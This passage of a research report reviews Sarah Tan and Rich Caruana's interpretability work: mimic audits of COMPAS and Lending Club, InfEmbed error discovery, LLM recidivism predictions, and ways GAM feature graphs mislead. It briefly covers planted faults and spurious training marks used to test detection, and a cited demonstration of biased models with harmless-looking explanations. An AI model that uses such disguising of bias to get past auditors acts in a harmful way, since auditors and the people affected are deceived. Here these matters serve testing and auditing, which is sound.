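The audit of Lending Club, an online lender, used more complete data. Tan and colleagues studied loans issued from 2007 to 2011 that had since matured, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They also tested for missing features and found no sign of any. In the outcome model, having a mortgage in 2007 or 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, raised the log-odds of default by as much as 0.2, but the effect in the mimic was much smaller. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club was slow to update its model as conditions changed. Part of the gap may only reflect the mimic's narrower range of predictions.

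### Biases that nobody suspected

Tan's earlier research had explained tree-based models by selecting representative examples. She writes in a 2018 statement on her doctoral research that the audit project "has piqued my interest in exploring interpretability for bias detection". The approach attracted her because an auditor need not know the biases beforehand. Her main example was the COMPAS age graph, which pointed to age groups that the team "had not suspected of bias". She also described a set of German credit records in which the error bars for German nationals were unusually wide. The data listed only a handful of them, which made the sample a poor basis for studying bias in lending.

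The statement is direct evidence that the joint project shaped her interests, but it doesn't describe Caruana's personal part in the project. She wrote her later papers without him, and the evidence for his influence on them varies by paper.

In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), Tan, Julius Adebayo, Kori Inkpen and Ece Kamar cite the audit and say they follow a similar approach. They use the same class of additive model, and apply it to people's judgements as well as to COMPAS. The judgements came from a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who had asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether 1,000 of the Broward defendants would reoffend. Twenty workers judged each defendant. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 67.0% of the time.

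Tan's team turned the workers' votes into a 10-point score and trained additive models to predict that score and COMPAS from the same features. Prior offences had the largest effect on both, followed by age, but the workers gave more weight than COMPAS to prior offences and to the seriousness of the charge. Dressel and Farid had told a separate group of workers each defendant's race, and that group rated Black defendants slightly higher and white defendants slightly lower. The shift was about 0.15 points and may partly reflect differences between the two groups of workers.

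COMPAS and the workers had similar accuracy but made some different mistakes, so combining them could improve predictions. Both were right about 49.0% of defendants and both wrong about 18.9%. COMPAS alone was right about 16.2% and the workers alone about 15.9%, so someone who always knew which to trust would be right 81.1% of the time. The team couldn't get close to that. Among the defendants on whom the two disagreed, their best combined model had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.59 for a model that used the workers' score and the defendants' features but not COMPAS. The margin of error was 0.07. On the few features in the data, the cases where COMPAS was right looked too much like the cases where the workers were right to tell them apart.

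### Errors with a common cause

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, pursued the aim of finding unsuspected faults with a different technique. Tan is the third of five authors. The method, InfEmbed, looks for groups of test cases that a model gets wrong for the same reason, and it defines the reason by the training examples responsible. The influence of a training example $z'$ on a test case $z$ is

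$$I(z',z)=\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)^{\top}H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on an example, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the error responds to small changes in them. $H_\theta$ describes the curvature of the average training error. The formula estimates how much the error on $z$ would change if the developer removed $z'$ and retrained the model. A full list of influences would be as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses each example into a short vector, usually of 100 numbers. Multiplying two examples' vectors together gives approximately the influence of one on the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups test cases with similar vectors.

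The team tested InfEmbed on planted faults, which was never done with the COMPAS method. On a benchmark of 1,235 deliberately damaged models, InfEmbed beat the previous best method in eight of nine combinations of data type and fault. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted blind spots, against 85% for the best rival, but its false discovery rate was 15%, against the rival's 7%. The researchers also added a mark to all the training X-rays from one age group. A model trained on them learned to rely on the mark and failed on unmarked X-rays from that group. InfEmbed found these failures, and about 80% of the training images it identified as their cause carried the mark.

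A result on ordinary photographs shows why it can be useful to search for errors without naming suspected problems in advance. InfEmbed grouped misclassified images of vine snakes and analogue clocks together. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions for this group all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. A person still has to spot the clock hand, and the test data must already contain the error. The method also requires the model's weights and training data, which a developer would have but an outsider auditing COMPAS would not.

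The connection to Tan's work with Caruana is this report's inference. The paper's aim matches Tan's 2018 statement, but the paper uses no additive models and presents its method as an advance on earlier work on influence functions and on grouping errors.

### Language models as judges of risk

Tan returned to the Broward defendants as last author of the 2024 study by Mallari and colleagues. The study compares three generative models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo) with COMPAS and with Dressel and Farid's workers on the same 1,000 people. The researchers gave each model the descriptions the workers had read and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years.

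The models' predictions matched the workers' for 83% to 87% of defendants, but matched those of COMPAS for only 60% to 67%. The workers and COMPAS agreed on 69%. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions resemble human ones. The design may explain part of the resemblance, because the models and the workers had the same few facts, while COMPAS used a questionnaire. The models' average accuracy was less than two percentage points below that of COMPAS, but they predicted reoffending too often, most of all for Hispanic defendants.

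Adding a photograph generally led the models to predict reoffending less often. A blank placeholder and a photograph of a random person had about the same effect as a photograph matched to the defendant's race and sex, so the researchers attributed the change to the presence of an image rather than its content. But the runs with photographs also included an instruction, absent from the text-only runs, that the model was a judge. That instruction might have caused some or all of the change.

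The team also tried a prompt, first tested on Anthropic's Claude, that tells a model to ignore protected characteristics because using them is illegal. The prompt mostly improved GPT-4o's accuracy or left it unchanged. With the prompt, Llama predicted reoffending far less often and became less accurate overall, while Mistral NeMo became less accurate on Black defendants. Other models, including newer ones, may respond differently, so a developer would have to test the prompt on each.

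Mallari and colleagues say they build on the 2018 comparison of people and COMPAS, which cited the audit. They don't cite the audit itself, so its influence on their study is indirect.

Tan also co-wrote two more recent papers. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) surveys 1,260 AI professionals about their treatment at work and doesn't audit a model. *MAStrike* (2026) tests systems made up of several AI agents. It estimates how much each agent contributes to the system's safety using Shapley values, which divide credit among the members of a group. Like a GA2M, this analysis covers both individual effects and interactions, but that resemblance alone is weak evidence of Caruana's influence.

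## When the graphs can mislead

The asthma repair and the COMPAS audit both rely on the assumption that a feature graph shows what the feature does in the model. Tan, Caruana and their co-authors later tested this assumption and found several situations in which a model predicts well but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from its graphs.

### One model, several sets of graphs

Suppose the outcome is $y = x_1x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1, so $y$ is 1 only when both features are 1. A GA2M can represent this in two ways that make identical predictions but have different graphs. It can put the whole effect into the heat map for the pair and leave both feature graphs flat, as if neither feature mattered alone. It can also represent $y$ as $x_1 + x_2$ minus a heat map that equals 1 whenever at least one feature is 1, so that each feature seems to add a full point.

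*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rule for choosing between such versions. Under this rule, an interaction includes only the effects that no smaller set of features can explain. Every row and column of a heat map must therefore average zero when each cell is weighted by how common its combination of values is. The paper's algorithm, purification, meets this condition by moving effects between terms without changing any prediction.

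1. Subtract each row's weighted average from the row, and add it to the graph of the row's feature at that value.
2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat until every average is zero. Correlated features need more than one pass, because correcting the columns disturbs the rows.
4. Centre each feature graph and move its average into the baseline.

The table shows the purified form of $y = x_1x_2$ in two populations, with the two features independent in both.

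| Term | Each feature is 1 in 50% of cases | Each feature is 1 in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (mean of $y$) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Main effect of a feature at 1 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Main effect of a feature at 0 | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Interaction, both at 1 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Interaction, one at 1 and one at 0 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Interaction, both at 0 | +0.25 | +0.81 |

In the 90% case, the heat map starts with a 1 in the cell where both features are 1, and 0 elsewhere. The row for $x_1 = 1$ averages 0.9. Moving that average into the graph of $x_1$ leaves 0.1 and −0.9 in the row. The columns now average 0.09 and −0.81, which become the main effect of $x_2$. Centring the graph of $x_1$ gives it the same two values and moves 0.81 into the baseline. For a case with both features at 1, the terms add up to 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, the cell's original value.

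The same formula produces different graphs in the two populations. Going from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 on the first graph and 0.9 on the second, because the other feature is nearly always present in the second population. The interaction accounts for a third of the variation in $y$ in the first population and about 5% in the second. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore get different graphs even if the underlying risks were the same. This is less of a problem in an audit, because its two models use the same records.

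Purification made a large difference on real data. In models trained to mimic COMPAS, many main effects from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those from a GAM, but after purification the two largely agreed. On California house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean.

GA2Ms need less correction because their training fits the single-feature curves first. Even so, in a model of deaths in intensive care, purification clearly changed a GA2M's graph for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure. Some purified curves also became more jagged, which suggests that noise had been hidden in the heat maps. The strength of the COMPAS effects also varied considerably depending on whether Lengerich and colleagues weighted cells by the training records, equally, or by a mixture of the two. They regard the true distribution of cases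 as the right weighting, but analysts seldom know it.

### Different training methods, different graphs

Purification can't help when two training methods produce models that really are different. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine kinds of single-feature GAM on ten datasets, ranging from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions. Four kinds were almost equally accurate. The EBM and a version of XGBoost had a mean AUC of 0.866, splines 0.865, and FLAM, a method that penalises jumps in a curve, 0.864. Their graphs still differed. On the Broward County records, splines showed risk rising strongly with length of stay, while FLAM showed no effect.

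The graphs for race also differed. The EBM trains on each feature in turn, so even a weak feature can account for some of the outcome. Chang and colleagues built a variant that always trains on whichever feature reduces the error most. It was almost as accurate but showed little or no effect of race, probably because it attributed that effect to stronger features correlated with race. An auditor using the variant could have concluded that race didn't matter. A flat graph for race is much better evidence of this when the training method spreads effects across features.

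The variant also tended to do worse on small groups. On the Broward records, its loss was 0.5% higher than the EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. There were only 31 of them, though, and one person could account for about the whole gap if the variant had given that person's actual outcome a probability of 20% instead of 50%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the variant did better than the EBM. Census data on income provide stronger evidence. The variant's loss on those data was 5% higher than the EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people recorded as "Other" and 7% higher for the 311 recorded as Indian or Eskimo. The increase for Black people and for Asian and Pacific people was close to the overall figure, so sparse models don't do disproportionately worse on every minority.

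Chang and colleagues also looked at whether the graphs reveal oddities in medical data. In one dataset from intensive care, someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this test for healthier patients, so risk drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM and FLAM both showed the drop, but the spline couldn't bend that quickly and distorted the curve from 300 to 600. The EBM's blood-pressure graph showed dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attributed to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

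One of their experiments casts doubt on the blood-pressure explanation. They treated fitted models as the truth, used them to generate new outcomes for real patients, and checked which methods recovered the original curves. When the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree-based methods still drew a drop at 175 and abrupt jumps at 225. Trees can evidently produce such features where no doctor's threshold exists, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as treatment records, before concluding that there is one.

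In this experiment, each method's score was its worst result across five kinds of true model, on a scale where 100 means it was the best method every time. FLAM averaged 53.8 and XGBoost 52.2, well ahead of the EBM at 38.1 and splines at 35.1. Chang and colleagues still ranked the EBM narrowly first overall, because they added up each method's ranks on six properties. One property was how many features a model uses, and the EBM's design encourages using many. Without that property, XGBoost would rank first. The advice to prefer trees to splines would still hold, although the study didn't include small datasets, where smoothness might help.

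### When there are more than two outcomes

With a yes-or-no outcome, a rising curve means a rising probability. This breaks down with three or more possible outcomes, because the model then has a separate curve for each outcome and every probability depends on all of them:

$$P(Y=k)=\frac{e^{F_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{F_j(x)}}$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the sum of the curves for outcome $k$, and $K$ is the number of outcomes. In an invented example, outcomes A, B and C start equally likely. As a feature increases, A's curve rises by 1 and the other two rise by 2. The probability of A falls from 33% to 16%, even though its curve rises.

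Adding the same function to every outcome's curve for a feature doesn't change the predictions, because it cancels in the fraction that gives each outcome's probability. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* illustrates this with six sets of graphs for one three-outcome model. The curves all rise in one set, all fall in another, and oscillate in a third, but the predictions are identical.

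Zhang, Tan, Caruana and their co-authors use this freedom to repair the graphs. They require each curve to rise where the average predicted probability of its outcome rises, and to fall where that probability falls. Among the sets of curves that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, which avoids needless jumps. At each step along the feature's axis, the algorithm subtracts the average change across all the curves, adjusting that amount if any curve would otherwise move in the wrong direction. In the invented example, the average change is 5/3, so A's curve now falls by 0.67 and the others rise by 0.33, while the probabilities stay the same.

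The team tried the repair on records of nearly four million US births in 2011, with 12 outcomes: survival, ten leading causes of death, and death from any other cause. The usual graphs, which compare each cause of death with survival, showed the risk of nearly every cause falling as birthweight rose. A medical expert who saw them asked why the causes didn't differ more. After the repair, the curve for congenital malformations peaked at 1.5 kg, sudden unexpected death was only slightly more likely in small babies, and death from accidents was less likely in the smallest. The smallest babies may die of something else first, so the accident curve doesn't necessarily mean that low birthweight protects babies from accidents.

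A repaired curve gives the right direction on average, but an individual's probability can still move the other way. The method also covered only single-feature curves, which aren't always enough. Graphs can describe a model correctly even when the model is poor. On a dataset of forest types, the additive model had a balanced accuracy (the share it got right in each class, averaged across classes) of 54%, against 94% for boosted trees.

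### Graphs of a neural network

Tan and Caruana also used additive models to explain neural networks, with the same distillation technique as in the audits. Unlike in the audits, they had the network and could check the graphs against it. The first draft, *Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), called the results "not yet conclusive". GA2Ms trained on a network's outputs matched its accuracy on yes-or-no questions but not on numerical ones. An expanded version added tests with known answers. The published version, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2023), focused on why different explanations of the same network disagree.

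Graphs made this way could in principle show patterns in the data that the network never learned. To rule that out, the team trained networks on data from a known formula with no interactions. An additive model trained directly on the data had an RMSE of 0.02. A large network had an RMSE of 0.14 and its additive explanation 0.12, while a small, inaccurate network and its explanation both had 0.46. The explanations thus reproduced the networks' mistakes, as faithful explanations should.

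A test on the pneumonia data showed the same thing. The team trained a network on blood oxygen and breathing rate values that experts had grouped into bins, such as "normal" and "high". They then trained the additive model on the network's outputs, but gave it only the original continuous values. Its graphs showed steps where the experts had put the bin boundaries.

The graphs also helped to find a fault in a network that predicted credit risk. FICO, a credit-scoring company, had asked entrants in a 2018 competition to make their predictions move in only one direction as each of 16 features increased. The graphs showed predictions moving the wrong way for one of these, the number of months since the applicant last opened an account. Tan and colleagues checked this by varying the feature in the network's own inputs, which an auditor of COMPAS can't do. Predictions rose instead of falling for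 70% of the applicants. The other 30% didn't follow the curve, which shows how much a single curve can leave out.

### Correlated features

When two features are strongly correlated, an effect of one can also appear in the other's graph. The team tested this with bicycle rental records. They first added 1.0 to the number of rentals (in the dataset's scaled units) whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. A matching bump appeared in the humidity graph. They then doubled the rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees. This time a bump appeared in the temperature graph and also in the graph for "feeling temperature", which they had not used to change the data. The two temperatures have a correlation of 0.988, while humidity's highest correlation with any other feature is 0.346.

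The experiment can't show whether the network spread the effect across both temperatures or the graphing method did. The network may have learned to rely on both because they are nearly interchangeable in the data, and if so, the graphs describe it correctly. Either way, a reader would be wrong to take the second graph as evidence that feeling temperature had its own effect on rentals. The same problem arises with race and neighbourhood. Chang and colleagues' variant avoids the spreading by attributing most of the effect to one feature, but that can be the wrong feature. Analysts therefore have to read the graphs of strongly correlated features together.

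### Effects that single curves leave out

The bicycle data also show how much an additive explanation can miss. The network's RMSE was 0.38, while its explanation by single-feature curves had an RMSE of 0.98. Adding feature pairs reduced this to 0.60. One likely reason is that demand peaks at commuting hours only on working days, so a single curve for the hour has to blend two patterns. On the pneumonia data, the explanation with single-feature curves was as accurate as the network, with an AUC of 0.82 for both, and adding pairs made no difference. An analyst can measure the gap in accuracy between the network and its explanation before deciding how far to trust the curves.

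Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, object to additive explanations more generally. They point out that effects with opposite signs can cancel, that averaging can erase interactions, and that graphs can show false patterns where data are scarce. Their example is

$$Y = x_1^2\,x_2\,(1+x_3)+\text{noise}$$

where the features are independent and $x_3$ averages −1. The factor $1+x_3$ then averages zero, so the average prediction is the same at every value of $x_1$. The graph for $x_1$ is flat even though changing $x_1$ can alter the outcome enormously.

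This criticism applies most strongly to single-feature graphs. With Liu and Hiabu's distributions, the purified interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is $(1-x_1^2)(1+x_3)$, so a GA2M that included this pair would show that $x_1$ matters. But about 46% of the variation, excluding noise, depends on all three features jointly, and no heat map of two features can show it.

Liu and Hiabu instead multiply curves and build a model from a few of these products. Among the readable models tested on 27 datasets with numerical outcomes, their method was the most accurate on 5, the EBM on 5, and an older method based on products on 13. Each result comes from one split of the data, and close rankings could change with a different split. Products suit some problems very well. On a dataset about social mobility, the new method's RMSE was 9.5 and the EBM's was 20.2. However, as Liu and Hiabu acknowledge, different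 sets of curves can produce the same predictions on the available data when multiplied. Their method therefore has its own version of the problem that purification addresses.

### Can people use the graphs?

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* includes a study of 50 people with some training in machine learning. Each saw one explanation of the bicycle network and answered questions about it. Of the first 24 people, some saw graphs of five features and the others saw a decision tree four levels deep. The next 14 saw graphs or a tree with two features, and the last 12 saw a short linear formula or a list of rules.

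| Result | Graphs, 5 features | Tree, 4 levels | Graphs, 2 features | Tree, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | not tested | not tested |
| Calculated how a change in temperature alters the prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Average time, minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

The groups were very small. The percentages fit 12 people in each of the first two groups and 7 in each of the next two, so four people found the data error with graphs and one found it with the tree. The error was that spring and winter appeared to be swapped. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as four to one about a third of the time. The difference in time is also uncertain, because the tree readers' times had a standard deviation of nearly 15 minutes.

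Two results are harder to attribute to chance. Three quarters of the people with five graphs described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, and nobody with the deeper tree did. All seven people with the small tree calculated changes correctly, compared with one of seven in another group. Chang and colleagues say that people can easily work out a GAM's prediction by reading values off the graphs and adding them, but only about 5 of the 19 people who saw graphs calculated the change correctly. The graphs seem better for noticing patterns than for arithmetic, which software can do anyway.

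The study tested whether people understood the explanation, but the explanation only roughly approximated the network. The five graphs had an RMSE of 1.07, nearly three times the network's, so a person could read them perfectly and still be wrong about what the network would predict.

### Explain the black box, or replace it?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black box models afterwards "is likely to perpetuate bad practices" and could do great harm. She wants developers to start with models that people can understand. Caruana's pneumonia model is one of these, so her objection applies to the distilled graphs and not to GA2Ms in general.

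Tan and her co-authors cite the objection in *Considerations*, along with a demonstration by Slack and colleagues that a developer can build a biased model whose explanations look harmless. They don't rebut the objection directly, but they advise people choosing an explanation to weigh trustworthiness, accuracy and ease of understanding together. The earlier paper on multiple outcomes presents explaining black boxes and building readable models as separate lines of work. The first rests on the belief that a black box is sometimes acceptable if tools can explain its decisions, and the second on the belief that transparency has value even when a black box is more accurate.

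Their own results often favour Rudin's position when the developer is free to choose the model. In the first draft, a GA2M trained directly on the bicycle data had an RMSE of 0.69, and one trained on the network's outputs had an RMSE of 0.68. Someone satisfied with that accuracy could use the direct model, whose graphs would show exactly how it makes predictions. On the pneumonia data, the network was no more accurate, so accuracy was no reason to keep it. Explaining a black-box model is easier to justify when it is much more accurate, as the network was for bicycles, or when an auditor cannot replace it, as in Rudin's own study of COMPAS.
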